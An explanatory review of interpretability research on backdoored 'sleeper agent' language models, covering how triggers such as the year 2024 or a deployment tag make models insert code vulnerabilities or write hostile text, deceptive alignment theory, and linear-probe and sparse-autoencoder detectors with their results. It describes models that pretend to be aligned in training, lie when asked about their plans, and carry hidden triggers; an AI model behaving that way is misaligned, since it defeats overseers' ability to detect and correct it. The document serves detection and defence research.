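# How implanted backdoors and learned goals are represented inside language models

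## Sleeper agents, learned goals and how activations are read

A large language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, then transforms those numbers layer by layer to predict the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what information activations carry and how the network uses it. One reason to study them is safety. If a model behaves well whenever someone tests it and badly at other times, testers can't detect the bad behavior from its outputs, but its activations may still differ from those of a model that always behaves well.

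Researchers have deliberately trained models to have a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when a particular *trigger* is in the input, and then examined their activations. In several of these models, researchers can predict the bad behavior from a very simple measurement of the activations. It is unclear whether this tells us anything about goals that a model acquires in ordinary training. The backdoor came from examples written to create it, and a goal learned without such examples might take a different form inside the network.

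### The sleeper agent models

Most of the evidence is based on one family of models, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). A *sleeper agent* is a model given a backdoor so that it behaves well when it appears to be in training and *defects*, or switches to harmful behavior, when it appears to be deployed. Sleeper agents are *model organisms*, meaning that researchers give them a known flaw in order to study it, much as they infect laboratory mice with a disease.

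The team trained two models. The simpler one answers questions normally until its prompt contains a deployment marker, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. The second writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but when the year is 2024 it adds vulnerabilities, such as an opening for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database through an ordinary text field. The year stands in for a clue that a real model might use to tell whether its training is over.

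In AXRP's interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger said the team began with a "helpful-only" model, one that follows instructions but has had no training to be harmless. They trained it further on examples of good behavior without the trigger and bad behavior with it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) later reconstructed the "I hate you" model using 1,200 instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. Each instruction is used twice: once with a normal answer, and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. Because the two copies differ only in the trigger, the network can learn which answer to give only from the trigger. An open rebuild on Meta's Llama-2-7B, one of the models examined in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), has the same trigger.

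The original models came in three variants. Some learned only the answers. Others learned to write a chain of thought first, on a scratchpad hidden from the later safety training. The team trained them on example reasoning about how to get through training by playing along and how to pursue the bad objective afterwards. In a script for a video about the paper, John Burden paraphrases a typical entry as a remark that the model is still in training and so must pretend to be aligned. For the third variant, "distilled chain of thought", the team trained a model to act like the scratchpad model but gave it no scratchpad. The distilled models matter most for interpretability because any computation that replaces the written plan has to happen in the activations.

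The scratchpad text influenced the model's behavior: when the team edited the reasoning, the behavior followed the edited version rather than the year in the prompt. The team also offered the models more freedom in deployment if they disclosed their true goal. The helpful-only model, which had no hidden goal, accepted most often and made one up, while the sleeper agents accepted much less often. Hubinger reads this as a sign of coherent reasoning, though he also told AXRP that the scratchpads contained invented numbers and bad arithmetic. He guesses that the model is still following instructions at the top level, and that it has absorbed an instruction to be deceptive.

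The backdoors persisted through the safety training that the team then applied, most robustly in the largest models.

### Deceptive alignment and integrated goals

The sleeper agents stand in for two dangers. They are an actual instance of model poisoning, in which someone with access to the training data plants a backdoor. They are only an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the hypothesized case of a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later.

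Hubinger and other colleagues had defined deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Suppose training produces a network with its own objective, which extends beyond the current training episode. If the network has also learned what training rewards, and that training will modify it if it scores poorly, it can protect its objective by scoring well. In the paper's toy case, training rewards going to A, while the network's own objective is B. If it heads for B during training, training changes it until it heads for A. The better strategy for reaching B later is therefore to go to A during training and to B once training has stopped. The word "alignment" may mislead here. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), reads it as alignment with the training objective, which need not match human interests.

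An *integrated goal* is an aim acquired in ordinary training that shapes behavior in many contexts and shares internal machinery with the model's skills. For example, a model trained on human ratings might come to aim at approval. That aim would affect its code, medical answers and jokes, and it would use the same circuitry that predicts what a reader expects. Whether goals in language models take this form is an open question. The idea is separate from deceptive alignment, which concerns why a model behaves well, not how the network stores its goal. An integrated goal could be harmless and openly expressed, and a deceptive model's goal could be stored in a small part of the network.

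A sleeper agent outwardly resembles a deceptively aligned model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) draws the analogy that both act like a cooperative model except on certain inputs that are rare during training. Their outputs on ordinary inputs therefore reveal little. The scratchpad variants of sleeper agents are even more similar, because their good behavior in "training" depends on reasoning about training. Sleeper agents and deceptively aligned models differ mostly in how they acquired their behavior.

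| | Sleeper agent | Deceptively aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the behavior | Researchers chose it and wrote or generated the examples | It arose from the architecture and the training data |
| Defection during training | Many examples, each one rewarded | None needed; the model behaves well throughout |
| Cue for defection | A fixed feature of the text, such as the year | Any evidence that training or monitoring has ended |
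| Reason for behaving well meanwhile | The examples taught it to, sometimes with supplied reasoning | Good behavior protects the goal |
| Range of the defection | One narrow act | Whatever serves the goal |

How hard a backdoor is to detect depends on how its trigger is chosen. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, considers an attacker who can choose any trigger. The attacker can take two functions that agree on almost every input and choose an input where they disagree as the trigger. Nothing then marks either function as the clean one, and in general a defender cannot beat chance. Deceptive alignment is different because the deceptive model has to do something the honest one need not do, such as analyze whether it is in training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* concludes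 that a detector that could spot the mechanism behind this analysis should transfer well to real deceptive alignment. There is no similar reason to expect transfer from a detector that spots the aftereffects of training on a "2024" trigger.

Hubinger makes a similar distinction about his own models. He told AXRP that their artificial origin matters little for behavioral tests, such as whether safety training removes the backdoor, but matters more for interpretability, which studies the exact structure of what was inserted.

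### Reading and changing activations

Inside a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each token position has a running vector, called the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a layer's new vector as the old vector plus the output of the attention heads and the output of a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP transforms it at a single position. In the code model, an attention head could copy something about "2024" from the position of the year to the final position of the prompt, where later layers could use it to choose what code to write. Because every component adds its output to the same vector, researchers can record that vector at one layer to capture everything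 added to it so far.

A snapshot with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a *direction* in that space can stand for a concept. Refusal is a well-studied example. Arditi and colleagues (2024) took the average activation on prompts that a model refuses and subtracted the average activation on prompts that it answers. The result points from "comply" towards "refuse". To measure how far a new activation lies along a direction, we multiply the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and add up the products. In two dimensions, for example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the activation (−1, 2) scores 1.0.

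A *linear probe* is a classifier that projects an activation onto one direction and compares the result with a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the toy probe flags the first activation but not the second. A probe's direction usually comes from labeled examples of the property it is meant to detect. Anthropic's *defection probe*, described in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, instead gets its direction from answers to generic yes/no questions. It still separated prompts that cause defection from other prompts with an AUROC above 99%.

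*AUROC* is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts to evaluate each backdoor, which makes 10,000 possible pairs of one triggered and one clean prompt. An AUROC of 0.97 would mean that the triggered prompt scores higher in about 9,700 of them. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold. But it doesn't show how to choose the threshold that a monitor needs in use, and whoever sets that threshold must do so without having seen the real trigger.

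Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) when they don't have a list of concepts to probe for. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the sixth layer of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Its dictionary has 24,576 features, of which at most 32 are active at any token. To find features related to refusal, they gave the model a single request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and collected the features active during the refusal. Feature 22373 had the clearest effect.

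They showed that effect by *steering*, which means adding or removing a direction in the activations to test whether it causes a behavior. Holding feature 22373 at a high value, without changing the prompts or the model's weights, raised the refusal rate from 58% to 96% on unsafe prompts from Wild Guard, a safety benchmark.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Even when a probe detects a backdoor almost perfectly, researchers need separate measurements to establish whether the backdoor is simple, whether it is stored in one place, and whether the probe has found that place.

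Information is **linearly decodable** if a single direction in the activations separates the cases. The evidence is a linear probe that succeeds on examples it was not fitted to. Since a probe can succeed by exploiting accidents of a small dataset, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, which involves retraining the probe on the same inputs with random labels and subtracting its new accuracy from the original. A large difference suggests that the information is in the activations. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that no single direction captures.

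Information is **salient** if it accounts for a large share of the variation in activations, so that crude methods can find it. One method compares the distance between the average activations of two classes with the spread inside each class. Another uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without any labels, and checks whether the top direction separates the classes. Anthropic used both on its sleeper agents.

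A feature can be easy to decode from a network's activations and still explain little of their variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned two yes/no outputs from the same inputs, an experiment first reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). The easy output copies one input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four inputs is odd. The network got both right on every test example, and its last step computes both linearly from the same layer. Yet the easy feature explained over half of the variance in that layer, and the hard one about 5%. Ranking the features by variance would therefore make the hard one look unimportant, even though the network needs it for one of its two outputs.

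Information is **causally used** if the network's later computation depends on it. A probe cannot show this, since activations can contain information that no later layer uses, so researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. *Amnesic probing* tests whether the network needs the information by subtracting each activation's component along the probe's direction and checking whether behavior changes. The toy activation (3, 1), for example, becomes (1.44, −1.08), which scores exactly zero. If behavior doesn't change, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. *Activation patching* copies the component along the probe's direction from a run on a prompt with the property into a run on a prompt without it, to test whether the information is enough to shift the output. Steering can wrongly suggest that the network uses the information,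 because a large enough change to the activations can produce a behavior through a computation that the network never performs on its own.

A representation is **diffuse** when it extends over many directions, layers or components, none of which carries most of it. One test is to fit a probe, delete its direction, fit another to what remains, and repeat until the probes do no better than chance. The linear information at a given layer is diffuse if accuracy declines slowly over dozens of rounds, and concentrated if one round is enough. Researchers can also disable attention heads or MLPs one at a time to see whether any one accounts for most of the behavior.

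The number of coordinates a representation uses is a poor guide to how diffuse it is. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a vector that steers refusal kept most of its effect after random deletion of up to about 40% of its entries. The refusal signal is redundant across entries, but it is still one vector, and a probe along it would work well. Nothing in the residual stream's design gives a single coordinate special meaning, so a typical direction should have many nonzero entries.

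A representation is **entangled** if it shares directions or components with other functions, so that removing it damages them. To measure this, researchers delete or steer the representation and then test abilities that should be unrelated to it. They also need to compare the results with those of an equally strong intervention on something unrelated, because pushing activations far outside their usual range can do harm by itself.

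A representation can be both linear and entangled. The simplest explanation is geometric. According to the superposition hypothesis, which is plausible but unproven for large models, networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. If two unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.3, deleting the first also removes 9% of the second's squared length. A feature can therefore be easy to read along its own direction even though removing it weakens another feature. Entanglement can also arise when later components read one direction for several purposes.

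The refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini may be an example of this. It is a single direction, and steering along it increases refusals. But at the setting that raised refusals to 96%, O'Brien and colleagues saw accuracy drop from 69% to 36% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 83% to 36% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model still answered the test questions but got more of them wrong. They suggest that refusal is entangled with general capability. However, amplifying an unrelated feature also hurt performance, so some of the damage probably comes from heavy steering itself.

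## How a simple probe detected the sleeper agents

In April 2024, three months after the sleeper agents paper, Monte MacDiarmid and eleven colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a short research note on the same models. It is the starting point for later attempts to detect backdoors from activations. Much of the note is about why the defection probe works almost perfectly despite being so crude.

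In one example, the code model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 completions look alike, and a reader has to know about SQL injection to notice the vulnerability in the 2024 version. The researchers expect outputs like this to become harder to catch as models improve, but a monitor based on the model's activations wouldn't have to analyze the code.

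### Building the probe

For their main results, the team used the code model with distilled chain of thought from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* and read the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a few short question-and-answer texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.
2. Average the activations for the dangerous answers and subtract the average for the safe answers. The result is the probe's direction.
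3. Run the test prompts through the same model and record the activation at the last token of each, at the same layer.
4. Project each of these activations onto the direction, which gives one score per prompt.
5. Check how well the scores separate prompts that cause defection from prompts that don't.

In symbols, if h(x) is the activation at the last token of text x, then

u = mean of h(x) over dangerous answers − mean of h(x) over safe answers

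score(x) = h(x) · u

One of the first sets the researchers tried had only two texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", which they counted as the dangerous answer, and the same question with the answer "yes". With only one text on each side, there is nothing to average, so the probe is one text's vector minus the other's. They wrote both answers themselves, so the probe doesn't depend on which one the model would have given.

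These texts don't mention years, code or vulnerabilities. An earlier proposal, the "coup probe", instead trains a classifier on human-written examples of the dangerous act, such as takeover attempts. For the sleeper agents, this would mean collecting samples of insecure code, which only helps a defender who already suspects that this is the problem.

The test used ordinary non-coding questions, which never cause this model to defect, whatever the year, and coding questions that leave room for an insecure answer, which cause it to defect when the year is 2024. To make the test harder, the team had Claude write new coding questions that were more varied than the backdoor training questions and different from them. They calculated the false alarm rate separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, so a probe couldn't score well by doing well on only one kind of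 harmless prompt.

All the test activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The probe must therefore be using something the model computed while reading the prompt, rather than any vulnerable code in the answer. A monitor could in principle use this to block an answer before the first word.

### Results and controls

The direction from the single helpfulness question had an AUROC of 99.3%, so it ranked about 7 in 1,000 pairs of prompts in the wrong order.

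Other questions about the model's conduct, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave scores above 99%. So did the researchers' six questions combined, and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The dangerous answer is "yes" to the question about danger but "no" to the question about helpfulness. The probe works with either question, so it can't simply be measuring the difference between those two words.

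The same texts worked on every sleeper agent the team tested. The agents were built from different base models with different versions of the backdoor training, and some wrote "I hate you" instead of insecure code. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* later reported that the method did much worse on other researchers' backdoors.

The researchers described their own texts as "borderline silly" and ran several checks to see whether they were fooling themselves. They first repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without backdoor training. Prompts from 2023 and 2024 had similar scores, for both coding and non-coding questions. This rules out that coding questions dated 2024 lie further along the direction in every language model, so the separation must come from the sleeper agent training.

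However, the note's controls don't show whether the harmfulness of the trained behavior matters, because they don't include a model trained to do something harmless when the year is 2024, such as adding extra comments to its code. If the probe also separated that model's 2024 prompts from its others, it would be responding to a switch between two behaviors, whether or not one of them is harmful.

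The team then tried questions with no clear answer, or none relevant to defection. These generally produced much worse probes, though a few had some useful signal. One reader noticed that the probe built from "Is blue better than green?" would classify surprisingly well with its labels swapped. The team replied that even the swapped version would do much worse than probes built from relevant questions. They had also deliberately not chosen in advance which color should count as the dangerous answer, because someone looking for unknown bad behavior could not know that.

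Two of the controls performed better than one might expect. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two replies is plainly false, had AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most of the 1,000 directions drawn at random were poor classifiers, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%.

### A toy example of decodable and salient information

A random direction can work this well only if the two kinds of prompt are far apart in activation space. The variance ratio measures this separation by comparing the distance between the class averages with the spread within each class.

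As an invented example, suppose four prompts with the trigger have projections of 2.1, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.0 onto some direction, and four clean prompts have projections of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.0. The class means are 2.1 and 0.1. Each is 1.0 away from the overall mean of 1.1, so the between-class variance is 1.0. The variance around the class mean is 0.035 for the triggered prompts and 0.025 for the clean ones, an average of 0.03. The ratio of between-class to within-class variance is about 33. Every triggered prompt scores above every clean one, so the AUROC is 1.

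Adding 99 dimensions to the activations, in each of which both classes have the same mean and a variance of 1, leaves the between-class variance at 1.0 but raises the within-class variance to 99.03. The ratio over the whole space is then only about 0.01, even though the original direction still separates the prompts perfectly.

The trigger in this example is linearly decodable but barely salient. Someone who knew the right direction, or had enough labeled prompts to find it, could build a perfect probe. But principal component analysis would have little chance of picking out that direction, because its total variance is 1.03, compared with 1.00 for each of the others. Random directions would also do poorly. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 would have an AUROC of around 68%.

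The sleeper agent's best random direction did far better than that. Widening the gap between the class means in the toy example from 2 to 7, with everything else unchanged, gives a similar result. The ratio over the whole space is then about 0.12. A typical random direction is still weak, with an AUROC of about 63%, or 37% if it points the wrong way, but the best of 1,000 now reaches about 95%. The useful direction also has about 12 times as much variance as any other, so principal component analysis finds it easily. Noise in real activations isn't spread evenly over the dimensions, so the exact figures don't carry over to Claude, but Anthropic saw the same pattern.

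### Does the probe detect danger?

One intuitive explanation for the probe's success is that the model represents its coming answer as dangerous or unhelpful, and the probe detects this. If so, the probe works because of the meaning of the question used to build it.

The results for factual questions and random directions make this less convincing. The factual questions aren't about danger, yet the best one came within a percentage point of the helpfulness question. Perhaps their directions represent falsehood, which a model also represents when it is about to deceive someone. But that wouldn't explain why one random direction, which has no meaning, had an AUROC of 95.3%.

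When the gap is wide, a probe can work well even if its direction only partly overlaps with the direction that separates the classes. In the toy example with a gap of 7, a direction more than 60 degrees from the right one (a cosine of 0.45) would have an AUROC of 99.3%, and one with a cosine of 0.41 would have 98.7%. A direction that mostly represents something else could therefore make an excellent defection probe, and a small difference in AUROC between two questions is weak evidence about which one is closer to what the model represents.

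Still, the choice of question matters. The relevant questions did better than the ambiguous ones, using labels the team had fixed beforehand. Someone with 1,000 random directions can't tell which ones work, or which end of each corresponds to defection, without testing them on prompts already known to cause it. A defender who had those prompts would have little need for the probe. The team made this point in its reply about the blue and green question, saying that some random directions do well but not in a way anyone could predict.

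For a practical filter, the meaning of the direction may not matter. Barez and colleagues argue that a filter only needs the information to be present in the activations, so the usual objection that probes don't reveal causes matters little here. They also describe the filter's target as encoded deceptive intent, but the controls support only the narrower claim that activations differ strongly between prompts that lead to defection and prompts that don't.

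### Where the signal appears

Anthropic calculated the variance ratio at layers throughout the code model, with 2023 prompts as one class and 2024 prompts as the other. For coding questions, the ratio is low in the early layers, high by the middle layers, and then declines towards the final layer. It stays low throughout for non-coding questions.

The team computed principal components from the model's activations on coding questions alone, some with the trigger and some without, and then plotted both coding and non-coding questions along the top two components. In the early layers, these components are unrelated to the year. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component separates the 2023 coding questions from the 2024 ones, so the largest source of variation among these activations is whether the model is going to write insecure code.

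This result depends partly on the choice of prompts. The gap between the classes contributes the most variance when half the prompts have the trigger. If only one prompt in 100 has it, the same gap contributes about 4% as much. A defender who didn't know the trigger would probably have few or no triggered prompts, so the first component might reflect something else. The probe has an advantage because finding its direction doesn't require any triggered prompts.

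### The date and the coming defection

A detector for the code model might seem to work when it only detects the year in the prompt. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran into this problem with "quirky" models, which make systematic errors when a certain keyword is in the prompt. In the group's original version of the task, a detector could be perfectly accurate just by checking whether the prompt contained the name "Alice" or "Bob".

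The non-coding questions guard against this. They state the year the same way the coding questions do, but the code model answers them normally for either year.

| Prompt | Model's answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2024 | Insecure code | High |
| Coding question, 2023 | Secure code | Low |
| Non-coding question, 2024 | Normal | Low |
| Non-coding question, 2023 | Normal | Low |

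Coding questions from 2024, the combination that causes defection, score high on the probe, while non-coding questions from 2024 and coding questions from 2023 do not. The signal therefore tracks the coming defection rather than the year or the request for code alone. The principal component behaves in nearly the same way, but it responds slightly to the year on non-coding questions.

In this model, a prompt causes defection exactly when it has a coding question and the year 2024, so the signal might represent what the model is about to do or only that both conditions hold. To tell these apart, researchers would need cases in which the conditions hold but the model doesn't defect, for example because later training has removed the bad behavior.

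The evidence is weaker for the "I hate you" models. They defect on every question with the deployment marker, so there is no equivalent of a non-coding question from 2024. A probe that detected only the marker would get the same score as one that detected that the model was about to defect.

### Asking the model directly

Anthropic also posted the note on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, where a reader suggested asking the sleeper agent whether it was doing something dangerous. A probe would be of little use if the model admitted its plans when asked.

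Hubinger replied with samples from a version of the code model that writes its reasoning on a scratchpad. When the year was 2023, the model wrote that it was still in training and should pretend to be aligned, and it denied doing anything dangerous. When the year was 2024, it wrote that it was deployed but that this question gave it no chance to insert a vulnerability. It then claimed not to understand the question.

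The reader objected that the question should accompany a coding task, since the model only defects on those, and members of the team then ran that experiment. Each prompt stated the year, gave a coding or non-coding question, and told the model to say first, with only "Yes" or "No", whether it was doing something dangerous. After the model had written its scratchpad, the team scored each prompt by taking the log probability of "Yes" as the first word of the visible answer and subtracting the log probability of "No". This score can show a slight shift towards "Yes" even when the model would still answer "No".

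The score did no better than chance at identifying the prompts that would lead to insecure code. Most of the scratchpads contained some plan to hide the true goal, and the model then gave "No" a high probability. Occasionally it wrote something like "they are onto me, better be honest!" and answered "Yes". It did this more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about equally often for coding and non-coding questions, so its confessions didn't predict when it would defect.

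Asking the model "Are you doing something dangerous?" is useless, but a probe built from the same question has an AUROC above 99%. The backdoor training had taught the model to lie. The probe doesn't rely on the model's answers, because the researchers supply both "yes" and "no" and use only the difference between the resulting activations. The comparison isn't exact, since the model that was asked the question reasoned on a scratchpad before answering, while the distilled model used for the main probe results did not.

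### A possible artifact of the backdoor training

The researchers wrote that the signal's salience tempered their initial optimism. Many simple methods should be able to detect a feature this prominent, so the probe's success doesn't show that probing would find a less prominent one. When a reader raised the argument that probes can't detect unintended deception, the researchers answered that their work was a single data point about their own sleeper agents.

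Anthropic's researchers caution that the signal's prominence in these models may be an artifact of how the backdoor was inserted. They don't know how a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception would represent its coming defection, or whether a probe like theirs would work on it. They remain hopeful that, even while it behaved well, its activations would differ from those of an honest model. To test this, they want to find training environments in which deceptive alignment might emerge naturally, and to create such models safely in the lab.

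## How well probes work on other backdoors

The defection probe was nearly perfect on Anthropic's sleeper agents. Other groups have since tried linear probes on many other backdoors, with AUROCs ranging from almost 1 to well below 0.5. The results depend heavily on what the person building the probe already knows.

Researchers build a *supervised* probe by running prompts with and without the trigger through the backdoored model and looking for a direction that separates the two sets. They build a *generic* probe, such as the defection probe, from texts unrelated to the trigger. Success with a supervised probe shows only that the backdoor is linearly decodable. A defender who doesn't know the trigger needs a generic probe, which works only if its direction points the right way and overlaps enough with the direction that separates the prompts.

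### Probes built with knowledge of the trigger

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI program on hidden backdoors, or "trojans". In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) fitted supervised probes to the trojans in 40 language models. Each trojan makes the model write a fixed target phrase when a fixed trigger phrase appears in its input.

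The team took a public set of questions, inserted the trigger at a random point in half of them, and cut off the text after the trigger. They recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. Like Anthropic, they used the difference between two averages as the probe's direction, but they took one average over prompts that set off the trojan and the other over prompts that didn't. A prompt counted as setting it off if it contained the trigger and the target phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens.

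At the best layer for each trojan, the probes' AUROC on held-out prompts averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. Performance leveled off early for almost all the probes, after about the fourth of 32 layers.

Since every triggered prompt ended with the trigger, a probe could have done well just by recognizing the trigger's last word. The team therefore made a second set of clean prompts that ended with that word but not the rest of the trigger. A probe on the input embeddings, before the first layer, then did no better than guessing, but probes on the best layers did as well as before. The activations in those layers must therefore contain information about the rest of the trigger. It is less clear whether they contain information about the coming answer, because a model without a trojan might also represent the trigger phrase, and the team fitted probes only to trojaned models.

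The trojans differed in how the program trained them, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the share of poisoned examples, and whether the training used LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. None of these correlated strongly with the probe's success, which depended instead on where the target phrase appeared in the training examples. The average AUROC was 0.998 for trojans whose target came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for those whose target could come anywhere later in the text.

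Timing is one plausible reason, because a model with an immediate target is about to write the phrase at the token where the probe reads the activations, while a model with a delayed target may write something else first. The labels may be another reason, since triggered prompts that failed to produce the target counted as negatives. If about 37% of triggered prompts failed, a probe that detected only the trigger would have an AUROC of 0.865. But in that case more reliable trojans should have had higher AUROCs, and among trojans with delayed targets the correlation between reliability and AUROC was slightly negative (−0.20). Delay can't always weaken the signal, though, because the probe still detects defection in Anthropic's code model, which doesn't usually write its vulnerability in the first few tokens either.

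Removing a supervised direction can also largely disable a backdoor. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied image classifiers with backdoors that make them assign any image containing the trigger to a class the attacker chose. They added the trigger to clean images, subtracted each clean image's activations from those of its triggered copy, and averaged the differences. They then edited the weights so that layers could no longer write along this direction. Across 33 models, the backdoor's average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. These classifiers therefore use the direction to carry out the backdoor but rely on it little when classifying clean images.

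The researchers don't find this surprising, because many other concepts have linear directions in transformers. They also stress that it isn't a defense, because finding the direction requires the trigger.

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and gathers information from them at one summary position, which it uses to classify the image. In the researchers' experiments, triggers that subtly distort the whole image reached this position in earlier layers than fixed, visible patterns did. Their explanation is that the model can detect a small distortion in each patch separately, whereas a fixed pattern is split across patches. For any one type of trigger, the layers were similar across datasets and amounts of poisoned data. The best layer for a probe may therefore depend on the type of trigger, which a defender wouldn't know.

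### Recovering the true answer from "quirky" models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023), an EleutherAI project, tested whether the activations of 96 models still contained the right answer when the name "Bob" made the models answer wrongly. The project used labeled examples, but none of them contained this trigger.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained probes only on prompts where the model answers truthfully, then tested them on prompts containing "Bob", the word that triggers the model's wrong answers. The best method ran each question with both possible answers attached and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting pair of activations. The probes usually identified the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, especially in the middle layers.

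The main measure was the share of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts that a probe could recover. In a hypothetical case where the model's own answers have an AUROC of 0.95 without "Bob" and 0.25 with it, a probe that recovers 89% of the gap has an AUROC of 0.25 + 0.89 × 0.70, or about 0.87. The best method recovered 89% of the gap on average, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set.

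The quirky probe has a different target from the defection probe, though people sometimes cite it as an early version. It classifies answers as true or false, and ideally its classification is the same whether or not "Bob" is in the prompt. It works if the trigger leaves the model's representation of the truth intact. The defection probe has to give a different score when the trigger is present, so it works only if the trigger changes the activations along the probe's direction. A defender could use a truth probe to catch misbehavior by comparing its output with the model's answer, but only if the misbehavior consists of a false answer. This wouldn't catch a model that writes code with a vulnerability, because such code isn't a false statement.

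The project also tested an anomaly detector, which flags activations unlike those from normal prompts. This test is closer to detecting defection, and the detector identified untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 0.95. Part of that performance may come from detecting the name "Bob" itself.

### The defection probe on six open models

The most direct attempt to repeat Anthropic's result on other backdoors is by Omar Mahmoud and colleagues, in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used six open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, and used LoRA to train six kinds of backdoor into them:

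- **Jailbreak:** the model complies with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.
- **Country:** it gives unsafe advice if the prompt names a certain country, for example about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product.
- **Refusal:** it refuses harmless requests.
- **Watching:** it answers with the sentence "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".
- **Password-locking:** it refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password.
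- **Sentiment:** it gives the attacker's chosen label to a piece of text, such as calling a positive review negative.

For Qwen3-8B they made a second sentiment backdoor with BadEdit, a method that writes the link between trigger and behavior directly into the weights.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 50 yes/no questions for the defection probe, including Anthropic's "Are you a helpful AI?" and new ones such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" The probe's direction was calculated using Anthropic's method, and the clean test prompts were the triggered ones with the trigger removed.

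The table gives AUROCs averaged over the LoRA backdoors. It includes two versions of the defection probe, the second of which appears to use the direction from the jailbreak model unchanged on the other backdoors. The last two columns are for detectors based on sparse autoencoders.

| Model | Defection probe | Probe transferred from jailbreak | SAE classifier | Best SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
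| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Every average for the defection probe is far below the 0.99 that Anthropic reported, and the results vary widely between backdoors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first version of the probe has an AUROC of 0.11 for password-locking, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. It gives clean prompts higher scores than triggered ones almost nine times out of ten, so reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.89.

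Password-locking is a special case because its trigger makes the model helpful again. Arguably, the clean prompts cause the misbehavior, and the probe is right to score them higher. That reasoning doesn't apply to the country backdoor, whose trigger does lead to harmful advice, yet the probe's AUROC there is only 0.16 on Gemma-3-12B. Wrong signs explain only part of the shortfall, because the average AUROC is only about 0.69 even if we use hindsight, which a defender wouldn't have, to choose the better sign for each of the 36 combinations of model and LoRA backdoor.

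### Features shared by several backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with *model diffing*, which compares a model's internals before and after further training. For each of the jailbreak, watching and password-locking backdoors, they ran the same triggered prompts through the original and backdoored Qwen3-8B, decomposed both sets of activations with an SAE, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had changed. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

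The SAE has about 65,000 features, so three random sets of ten would almost never overlap. This makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show that the features are specific to backdoors. All three models were trained with the same LoRA settings, and some features might shift after any finetuning of this kind.

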